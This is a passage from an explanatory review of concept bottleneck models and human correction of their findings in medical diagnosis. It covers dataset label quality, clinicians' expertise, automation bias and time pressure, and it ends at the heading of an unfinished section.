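# Human correction of model predictions in medical diagnosis and other high-pressure settings

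## What does it mean to correct a model's concepts?

Concept correction lets a person change a diagnostic model's answer by changing one of the findings it is based on. Most medical image classifiers go directly from an image to a diagnosis or severity grade, with no intermediate step that a clinician could check. A smaller group, called concept bottleneck models, works in two steps. These models first predict a set of findings, called concepts, that a person can name and look for in the image, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or a blue-white veil over a mole. They then compute the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A user who sees that a concept is wrong can replace it, and the model recomputes the diagnosis. Machine-learning papers usually call this a test-time intervention.

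Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name and modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but the idea is older. They cite versions from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which fell out of use once end-to-end neural networks proved more accurate. They expected corrections to help most where stakes are high, or where a person can identify the concepts more easily than the final label. Their example was a bird's wing colour, which an amateur can see without knowing the species. In medicine, a nurse or a family doctor might recognise a colour or a spur but be unable to grade the disease. Even if the mechanism works, such people may not be able to identify the concepts reliably in a hurry.

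### The two parts of the model

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept encoder, g, and a label predictor, f. Given an image x, the encoder returns a list of values, ĉ = g(x), one per concept. The label predictor computes the prediction, ŷ = f(g(x)), from that list alone.

A correction happens after the encoder predicts the concepts ĉ and before f computes the final prediction. The user replaces one or more entries of ĉ to give a new list c′, and the model returns ŷ′ = f(c′). The encoder does not run again, and the entries the user left alone keep their predicted values. The new list may hold the true values or simply reflect what the user believes, as *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) notes, and the model computes ŷ′ the same way in both cases.

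Correcting a concept changes a number inside the model and does not affect the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis. If swelling goes along with a worse grade in the training data, entering the right value for it can still make the predicted grade more accurate.

Developers need training images labeled with both a diagnosis and concepts, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. In independent training, developers fit g to the concept labels and separately fit f to predict the diagnosis from the true concept values. In sequential training, they fit g first and then fit f to predict the diagnosis from g's outputs. In joint training, they fit both at once, minimizing a weighted sum of the diagnosis error and the concept error. The choice affects how f responds when someone corrects a concept. Independent training fits f to true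 values, which are what a competent corrector supplies, whereas the other two methods fit f to the values g tends to produce.

### An invented skin lesion

The following example takes three findings from *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024), which uses them, among others, to tell melanoma from a harmless mole in dermoscopy (magnified photography of the skin). The weights and probabilities are made up.

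Let N stand for an atypical pigment network, V for a blue-white veil and S for irregular streaks, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The label predictor computes a score,

score = −3 + 2N + 1.5V + 0.8S,

and passes it through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The clinic refers every patient whose melanoma risk comes out at 50% or more.

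For one photograph the encoder returns 0.9 for the network, 0.35 for the veil and 0.48 for the streaks. These round to 1, 0 and 0. The score is −3 + 2 = −1, the risk is 27%, and the patient goes home. If the user looks at the photograph, sees a bluish haze over part of the lesion and sets V to 1, the score rises to 0.5 and the risk to 62%, and the patient gets a referral. The user can make this correction without knowing the weights or judging whether the lesion is a melanoma.

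Other corrections would have had different effects. The encoder was least certain about the streaks, which it scored at 0.48, but setting only that value to 1 gives a risk of 45%, too low for a referral. The most uncertain concept is therefore not always the one worth checking. If the user takes the network for a shadow or a hair and sets it to 0, the risk drops to 5%. And if the haze was glare from the lens, the correction that seemed useful led to a referral for a harmless mole.

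Rounding is a design choice. If f used the raw values 0.9, 0.35 and 0.48, the prediction for the same photograph would start at 43% and rise to 66% after the correction. Some label predictors use unbounded scores, where no number naturally means "present". Koh and colleagues therefore had to pick values in their bird experiments. They used the 95th percentile of the training scores for a concept that was present and the 5th percentile for one that was absent.

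### Correction, override and retraining

The user in the example could instead have overridden the model by ignoring the 27% and referring the patient anyway. She would have rejected the final answer but left the concepts as they were. The main reason to prefer a correction, according to Laguna and colleagues, is that findings and diagnosis often relate in nonlinear ways the user may not know. Someone who is sure there is a veil may not know how much it should change the risk when the network is also atypical. An override is still useful when a patient reports, for example, that the mole bled last week, because none of the three concepts covers bleeding and the user can't express it as a correction.

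Unlike retraining, which changes f or g and therefore the output for every later patient, correcting a concept leaves both unchanged. If the encoder misses the next patient's veil in the same way, that patient will also get 27%. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from corrections. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) combines concept correction and retraining in one tool for medical images. A clinician can change concepts on a single case to see what drives the prediction, then fine-tune the final classification layer if the same failure keeps recurring.

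Some faults require retraining, however careful the corrector is. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a concept-based skin classifier and published its weights. Ulcers (+1.19) and small visible blood vessels (+1.02) push the prediction towards malignant, as a dermatologist would expect, while a scar (−0.71) pushes it towards benign. But they point out that skin cancers that come back appear near the scar of the earlier operation. A clinician who correctly adds "scar" for a patient with such a cancer pushes the prediction towards benign, because correcting a concept doesn't change its weight.

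Users can also correct concepts in a model that was not built with a bottleneck. Laguna and colleagues do this with ordinary networks, including chest X-ray classifiers. They first train a small probe to read concepts from the network's internal activations. They then search for activations close to the original ones that make the probe return the user's values, and run the rest of the network on those activations. As before, the user changes a finding and the diagnosis changes, but the result now depends on how well the probe reads the concepts.

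### The knee X-ray result of 2020

The first evidence that corrections could help came from knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Their model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on an X-ray, which they shortened to a scale of 0 to 3. The model based each grade on ten concepts covering bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space in different parts of the knee.

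Without corrections, the three training methods gave root-mean-square errors of 0.418 to 0.435 of a grade, against 0.441 for a comparable network trained without concepts, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. Replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's values, one at a time, lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 after two replacements.

The gain depended on how the model was built. The independently trained version did slightly worse than the others without correction but best once all ten concepts were replaced, as expected with an f fitted to true values. A joint model that put very little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when it received correct values, because its concept scores had drifted from what their names meant. Such scores can contain extra information about the label, called leakage, which a correction erases. Replacing the small neural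 network in f with a linear formula, like the one in the skin example, also reduced the gain, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Accuracy figures from before correction don't reflect these differences, so a developer who reports only those figures has not shown that correcting the model's concepts improves its predictions.

In this experiment a program, not a person, looked up each concept's recorded value and entered it, which amounts to perfect correction. The drop to 0.3 carries over to a clinic only if the person making the corrections knows when to make them, gets them right, and has time.

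The program replaced concepts in the same order on every knee, whether or not the prediction was wrong, so it never had to judge when a correction was needed. It had set that order using a separate set of labelled knees, by replacing each concept alone and ranking the concepts by how much the grade improved. A user has no such ranking for the case in front of her unless a designer supplies one, and she has to notice the wrong entry in a list of mostly correct ones.

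Being right is the assumption that Koh and colleagues acknowledge most openly. They call their parallel results on birds optimistic, since those results assume experts who never misidentify a concept. A measure that Laguna and colleagues define makes it easy to see where this enters. They score a model by the expected fall in its loss,

E[ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ],

where L measures how far a prediction lies from the true label y, and the corrections c′ come from some distribution π. If π always returns the true values, the formula describes perfect correction. If π describes a tired junior doctor, it includes her mistakes, and the result can be negative. Researchers mostly choose the first option. Patrício and colleagues, for instance, took their corrections from the datasets' own annotations. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, are among those who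 also simulate a fallible corrector, one who is right on 80% of concepts.

The test set held 11,320 knees, so making two corrections per knee meant 22,640 readings. A program made them, which took none of a radiologist's time. Koh and colleagues saw a hint in their results that a single radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

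### Where the "true" values come from

A perfect correction copies the concept's label, so it can be no more accurate than that label. Concept labels are expensive, since a task with twenty concepts costs about twenty times as much to annotate as a task with one, and few medical datasets have them. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets that appear most often. Five of the ten are medical, but the most popular by far is a collection of bird photographs, which appears in 72 papers.

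| Dataset | Task | Size | Concepts | Papers | Problems flagged by Skirzyński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy labels, subjective concepts |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma or not | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective concepts |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy and missing labels, subjective concepts |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Severity of knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing labels (noise not checkable) |
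| PH2 | Melanoma or not | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective concepts |

The knee data behind the 2020 result have a gap that affects what "true" means. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed the concepts only in participants who reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zeros for everyone else, so a radiologist who spotted a faint spur on one of the unassessed knees and entered it would be counted as wrong. The zeros also meant that the concepts could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, which left a four-step scale. For eight of the ten concepts, the labels also come from a single reader.

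Labels in the largest chest X-ray collections have a different weakness, which is that nobody looked at the images to make them. For CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a rule-based program extracted 14 labels from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that mentions pneumonia only as the reason for the scan and to say that nothing suggested it. The program still labelled the image as pneumonia. Reading the reports more accurately would not fully solve the problem. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels that radiologists gave 500 studies from the reports with labels that radiologists gave the same studies from the images. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how one counts the uncertain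 cases. In 101 of the 500 studies, the radiologists reading the images saw an enlarged heart but the label from the report was negative. Part of the reason is that intensive-care reports often don't mention an enlarged heart when it hasn't changed.

Even the image readers disagree with one another. Their majority vote found atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 153 of those studies. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which breaks down the votes of five radiologists on the same test set, reports that all five found it in only 32. On many of the rest, a user who "corrects" the concept is siding with some radiologists against others.

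Concept labels for lung nodules on CT scans come from LIDC-IDRI, in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule. *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics and 3D CNNs* (2020) reports inconsistent ratings of spiculation and lobulation, the spikes and lobes along a nodule's edge, in 100 of the first 399 cases released. A spiked margin is one of the signs of malignancy, so the reliability of its label matters. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) uses LIDC-IDRI and the CBIS-DDSM mammograms to test how well a model performs when only some patients have concept labels.

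SkinCon looks like the best of these datasets because a dermatologist labelled every picture, but its published checks are weaker than they sound. In the first, a second dermatologist agreed with 97.6% of 1,082 concept labels on 323 pictures, but saw only the concepts already marked as present, so the check could not catch omissions. In the second, two dermatologists labelled pictures afresh and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts each of the 48 concepts separately, it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because a picture has between three and four concepts on average and a labeller who ticked nothing would agree about 93% of the time.

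The problem seems to be missing labels. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi et al., 2026) compared pictures of the same disease on light and dark skin. The odds that an image was labeled with erythema, or redness, in SkinCon were about a sixth as high on dark skin (odds ratio 0.17). A concept model trained on the labels reproduced the pattern on new images (odds ratio 0.25), though it never received skin tone as an input. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so missed labels are the likeliest explanation, but Li and colleagues could not confirm this from a second set of dermatologists' descriptions, which were based only on the same photographs. A clinician who corrects the model from the photograph may also miss the redness and leave the concept at "absent", which would be scored as correct against the dataset's labels.

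## Who does the correcting, and how does expertise affect it?

The person who checks a model's findings is often whoever is on duty, such as a trainee, a family doctor, a nurse or a laboratory technician. Their corrections help only if they recognise the findings and notice when the model gets one wrong. Research suggests that non-specialists recognise some findings nearly as well as experts, but that less experienced clinicians often follow a model when it is wrong.

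### Why the specialist is often absent

In an emergency, the doctor with the patient may have to act before a specialist has looked at the scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in four stroke centres that tried to speed up the response. Software searched CT scans for a blocked artery in the brain, and a messaging system alerted the team. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes earlier among the 243 patients treated. In concept correction, the doctor already with the patient instead checks what the software found.

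Patients in primary care usually see a generalist first, and in a rural practice the nearest dermatologist or eye specialist may be hours away. Some developers have responded by building software that works without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, which Sánchez also covers, software screened for retinal damage at the point of care, with no specialist reviewing the images there. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. A screening model that uses concepts would at least let the clinic's staff check some of its work.

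Specialists are also in short supply. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes AI as an increasingly realistic way to relieve the shortage of radiologists. But a hospital that buys a model for that reason has no spare radiologist to correct it, so residents (doctors training in the specialty) or staff who are not doctors will tend to do the checking. Pathology researchers Aneiros-Fernández, Montero Pavón and colleagues (2025) have already tried this in *Rapid and Efficient Screening of Helicobacter pylori in Gastric Samples*, giving the same kind of task to two pathologists, a resident, a laboratory technician and a biotechnologist whose usual job was genetic testing.

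### Is a finding easier to recognise than the diagnosis?

Non-specialists need help diagnosing melanoma. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies of how well doctors identify melanoma with dermoscopy. Experienced dermatologists detected 85.7% of melanomas and correctly cleared 81.3% of other lesions. Inexperienced dermatologists detected 78.0% and cleared 69.5%. Primary care physicians detected only 49.5% and cleared 91.3%. The groups did not all look at the same lesions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but primary care physicians detected a much smaller share of melanomas than either group of dermatologists.

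Breast imaging shows a similar gap. Radiologists rate breast images on a standard scale called BI-RADS, from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very likely cancer). *Prospective assessment of breast lesions AI classification model* compared junior and experienced radiologists who used BI-RADS on ultrasound. The area under the curve was 0.74 for the juniors and 0.89 for the experienced group. This measure is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random benign lesion.

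Neither result explains why the less experienced group did worse. A family doctor who misses a melanoma may have seen the blue-white veil without knowing that it matters, or she may not have seen it at all. Concept correction could help her in the first case, so its value to non-specialists depends on how well they see individual findings.

*Melanoma Detection by Non-Specialists* compared non-specialist and expert assessments of 129 skin lesions, made with the naked eye. It reports both the percentage of lesions on which they agreed and Cohen's kappa, whose formula is

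κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. On asymmetry, for example, the two sides agreed on 79.9% of lesions and kappa was 0.59, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half.

They agreed most on the "ugly duckling" sign, a mole that looks unlike the patient's others (96.9%, κ = 0.83), and on the diameter (89.9%, κ = 0.77). They agreed least on whether the border was irregular (74.4%, κ = 0.50). A non-specialist can measure the diameter with a ruler and compare a suspected ugly duckling with the patient's other moles, but has no such reference for the border and must already know how much irregularity is normal.

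These percentages matter more than they may seem to, because the user is competing with the model. Suppose the encoder is right about a yes-or-no finding with probability q, the user is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the user is the one who is right is

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)],

which is above one half only if r is greater than q. Take an invented encoder that is right 90% of the time, and count the expert's assessment as the truth. A non-specialist with the agreement rates above would be right in 78% of her disagreements with the model about the ugly duckling sign, 50% of those about diameter and 24% of those about the border. If she entered every disagreement about the border, she would make the concept less accurate. Real errors aren't independent, since a blurred photograph misleads both, and a user who corrects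 only when she is sure should do better than this. Still, the same person can be a good corrector of one concept and a bad corrector of another on the same screen.

Even experts often disagree about dermoscopic findings. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, 20 expert readers marked 31 features on 248 images, with five readers per image, and reached good or excellent agreement on only 14 features. The blue-white veil was among the eight with excellent agreement, with a score of 0.76 on Gwet's AC, a measure similar to kappa that tends to be higher for rare features. In *Interobserver Agreement on Dermoscopic Features*, seven dermatologists reviewed 182 melanomas, and their kappa for atypical blue-white structures was 0.62. So the veil, which changed the prediction in the earlier example, is one of the more dependable concepts. The other two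 findings in that example, an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks, were not among the eight features with excellent agreement.

*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* used a game-like app to collect labels from people with no dermoscopy training. It found good to excellent agreement between this crowd and a crowd of experts on every group of features it tested. The experts who first labelled the images agreed most on network structures and vessels and least on dots and globules, and the pattern was similar in the other groups of labellers. These results are encouraging, but a crowd's answer is more reliable than any one member's. If nine people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. A clinic with one nurse to ask would get only the reliability of a single crowd member.

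*Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers* compares how consistently novices and experienced readers identify ten markers of skin cancer and its precursors. The technique produces images of the layers below the skin's surface, and each group had three readers. The experienced readers agreed with one another more than the novices did on every marker, but the choice of marker affected agreement at least as much as experience did. Novices had a kappa of 0.63 on lobules (rounded nests of tumour cells), while experienced readers had a kappa of 0.49 on severe dysplasia (highly abnormal cells). The intervals around those two figures overlap, and novices who agree may be making the same mistake, so the comparison only shows that some findings are easier to judge consistently.

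| Study | Raters | Agreement on each finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Melanoma Detection by Non-Specialists* | Non-specialist against expert | Ugly duckling 0.83; diameter 0.77; asymmetry 0.59; colour 0.57; irregular border 0.50 |
| *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* | Experts with one another | Shiny white streaks 0.89; typical network 0.83; irregular globules 0.78; blue-white veil 0.76 (Gwet's AC) |
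| *Interobserver Agreement on Dermoscopic Features* | Dermatologists with one another | Atypical blue-white structures 0.62; shiny white lines 0.61 |
| *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers* | Novices with one another (experienced readers in brackets) | Lobules 0.63 (0.77); gaps around tumour nests 0.57 (0.74); severe dysplasia 0.41 (0.49) |

People outside a specialty can be trained to recognise a single finding. Aneiros-Fernández and colleagues trained a technician and a biotechnologist, neither with a medical degree, to recognise *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, on stained biopsy slides. The two read some literature and then went through 100 positive and 100 negative slides, with an expert pathologist to help when they were unsure. Without any software, the technician then matched the expert on 93.3% of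 test slides and the biotechnologist on 94.2%, close to the 95.0% reached by a fourth-year resident. The two pathologists reached 98.3%. Because the study had only one person in each of the non-medical roles, it doesn't show how well a typical technician would do.

Together, these studies suggest giving non-specialists concepts that they can measure or compare with something in view, and single structures that they have practised on. Concepts whose names contain "atypical" or "irregular" mostly need a specialist, because the user has to know the normal range. This is only a rule of thumb, since experts agree well on irregular globules, although their agreement is little evidence of how well a novice would judge them. Even specialists disagree on some concepts. The six readers of the skin-layer images agreed barely more than chance on whether the boundary between the two main layers of skin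 was well defined (κ = 0.07), and radiologists similarly disagree about atelectasis on chest X-rays, as described earlier. Correcting a model on such concepts may only replace one opinion with another.

### Do less experienced clinicians notice the model's errors?

A user who can recognise a veil may still not look for it once the model has marked it absent. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a wrong automated suggestion or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Most experiments on automation bias test final answers rather than concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about concept correction.

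In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

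When the suggestions were correct, the least and most experienced groups differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but when the suggestions were wrong, the gap was almost 26 points. A hospital that tested such a system on cases it mostly got right would therefore see little sign that the reader's experience mattered. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to more unnecessary biopsies. Experience protected readers only partly, since even the very experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

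The size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to clinics. Sánchez points out that a system wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the readers' decisions didn't affect any patients. The percentages also compare readings made with correct suggestions to those made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so we can't tell from them how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have misjudged without a suggestion. If readers behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the inexperienced group would get about 77% right overall and the very experienced group about 80%. These averages would be close even though both groups would still misjudge cases with wrong suggestions as often as before.

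Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, repeated the test with a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on MR scans. This task is closer to concept correction, because the reader checks one finding at one place. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false mark.

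The three least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the software, they rated 19 of 30 falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm. With the marks in view, they did so for only 7 and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 instead of 9. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both with and without the marks. Each group had only three people. Kim and colleagues had also told everyone to look at the marks before the scan, which probably made the marks more influential. Some of the deference was deliberate, as two radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it.

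In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases instead of images. Each description included a cancer risk attributed to AI. About half of the risks each resident saw were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The descriptions stated the findings, so the residents only had to interpret them and decide what to do next.

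Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the risk estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. On malignant cases, they fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The senior residents had noticed the problem, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the juniors. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had ten people and the standard was two radiologists' opinion of invented cases, but the difference between the groups is large.

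Even when the AI risk was correct, the junior residents put only 44% of the malignant cases into a suspicious BI-RADS category, against 84% for the seniors. The juniors had the findings but struggled to turn them into a category, a step that a concept model's label predictor would do for them. But a concept model also displays a diagnosis, and a resident reassured by a low risk may never go back to the concepts behind it.

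Training in AI has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

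Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Three of the recommendations were sound in both groups, so these averages understate the harm from a wrong one. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, flawed advice lowered reasoning scores on the other cases by about 23 points before adjustment, twice the average difference.

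Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. The trial adds to the evidence on that bias because it compared good advice with bad, but its main result does not separate junior from senior doctors, so it adds no evidence on the effect of experience.

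In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI received wrong advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that doctors can reject more bad advice when they can see which cases to doubt. A longer explanation may not have the same effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a misleading answer did no better after they saw the model's reasoning, though the estimates were very imprecise.

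Specialists, too, seem to have trouble catching errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with AI support. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors. But a concept the model wrongly lists as absent is the same kind of mistake, and a user in a hurry may have little reason to recheck it.

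Concepts may make automation bias less severe because they are easier to check than a diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that users defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI has helped doctors find polyps and breast cancers but has not clearly improved their reasoning on complex written cases. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same work as making one. A concept such as a blue-white veil is more like the marked spot. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis, and the aneurysm study counts against relying on it for beginners, since residents went along with false marks even though they could look at the marked spots. Studies that asked people to correct concepts, which a later section covers, test the idea more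 directly.

### Less experienced readers also gain from correct advice

The least experienced readers in the aneurysm study gained the most from the software's correct marks, but its wrong marks also misled them the most. The three inexperienced residents found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and 100% with the software. The more experienced groups found at least 94% on their own, so they had little room to improve. With the software, the residents' specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance.

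The *Helicobacter* study found the same pattern without an obvious downside. When the software drew boxes around suspected bacteria, the technician, the biotechnologist and the resident all reached 98.3%, matching the unaided score of the pathologists, who rose to 100% with the software. Each reader saw the same slides again after 60 days, so memory may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain why the gap between the professions almost closed.

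In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging read 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, the residents saw their own answers next to the output of a commercial AI system and could change them. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. They flagged 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%, without flagging noticeably more of the others. There was no second reading without AI, so part of the gain may come from looking again. Seeing their earlier answers may also have kept the residents from following the software too readily, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

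Novices may not always gain the most. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic physicians with language-model help and found no significant difference in benefit by seniority (P = 0.10). However, it left out junior physicians, and it says its sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

Inexperienced readers' gains and losses probably both come from their tendency to move towards the model's answer, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. The net effect depends on how often each happens. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, and Kim and colleagues note that when a condition is this rare, even highly accurate software produces more false alarms than true ones. A resident who accepted every mark the software made would find aneurysms she used to miss, but most of the people she sent for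 further tests would not have one.

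## What does time pressure do to checking and correcting?

A resident who accepts every mark the software makes may not have time to check them. In the experiments described here, people in a hurry judged less accurately on their own, and in most of the experiments they also followed the system's answers more. Some people also examined less of an image when they had an aid. Average accuracy can still stay high, because a good system makes fewer mistakes than a hurried person. But people probably catch fewer of the system's mistakes. An experiment with logic puzzles found this, but those with faces and tissue samples had too few such cases to tell.

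### Hurried people judge worse on their own

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants then answered with no time limit. After answering, they saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

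In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. For half the images, a simulated aid indicated whether the bag held a threat, and it was right 85% of the time.

Two experiments used medical images. In one, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. They had a ten-second countdown on half of the images. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues,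 2024), which draws on the same experiment, reports that the image blurred after three quarters of that time but that late answers still counted.

In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, Song, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested 12 trainee pathologists on 100 slides of stomach tissue. The trainees read the set once with no time limit and once with a limit of one hour, or 36 seconds per slide. One group used microscopes, one used digital slides, and one used digital slides with software that highlights suspected cancer.

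| Study | Limits compared | Effect of the tighter limit without an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 10 or 2 seconds per pair | Correct answers fell from 68% to 63% |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 or 5 seconds per bag | Correct answers fell from 90.4% to 83.7% (average of trials with and without the aid) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds per image | Average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points |
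| Song and colleagues | No limit or one hour for 100 slides | Sensitivity fell by 16.1 points and specificity by 5.2 (digital slides) |

The face-matching figures in the table are calculated from Hua and colleagues' reported averages. The pathologists' loss was small and only just significant in a one-sided test. The trainees' loss of sensitivity is the most worrying result because it means missed cancers. The luggage screeners also lost more on bags with a threat (9.4 points) than on harmless ones (4.0 points), although part of that difference may be because unanswered bags were counted as harmless. If hurried clinicians mainly miss findings, they will be poor at noticing when the model has wrongly marked a concept absent.

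Interruptions may harm accuracy less than deadlines do. An emergency doctor faces about ten interruptions an hour, according to Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. They ran three experiments in which residents diagnosed written cases without AI, and interruptions had no significant effect on accuracy in any of them. In the second experiment, with 78 internal medicine residents, the interrupted group scored 0.95 out of 2 and the uninterrupted group scored 0.94. The interrupted residents took longer, at 699 seconds per case compared with 505.

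In the third experiment, Alajaji and colleagues put 30 emergency residents under staged time pressure and interrupted half of them. Bars on the screen showed all the residents falling behind schedule, whatever their real speed. The interrupted residents got 42% of cases at least partly right, compared with 37% for the others. Because both groups saw the bars, the comparison can't show the effect of time pressure, only that of interruptions. With 15 residents in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect. Earlier experiments cited by Alajaji and colleagues found that time pressure lowered diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers attributed to stress and to doctors thinking of fewer possible diagnoses. Interruptions may mostly use up time, and on a shift of fixed length, some of that time could come from checking.

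### When is a check worth the time?

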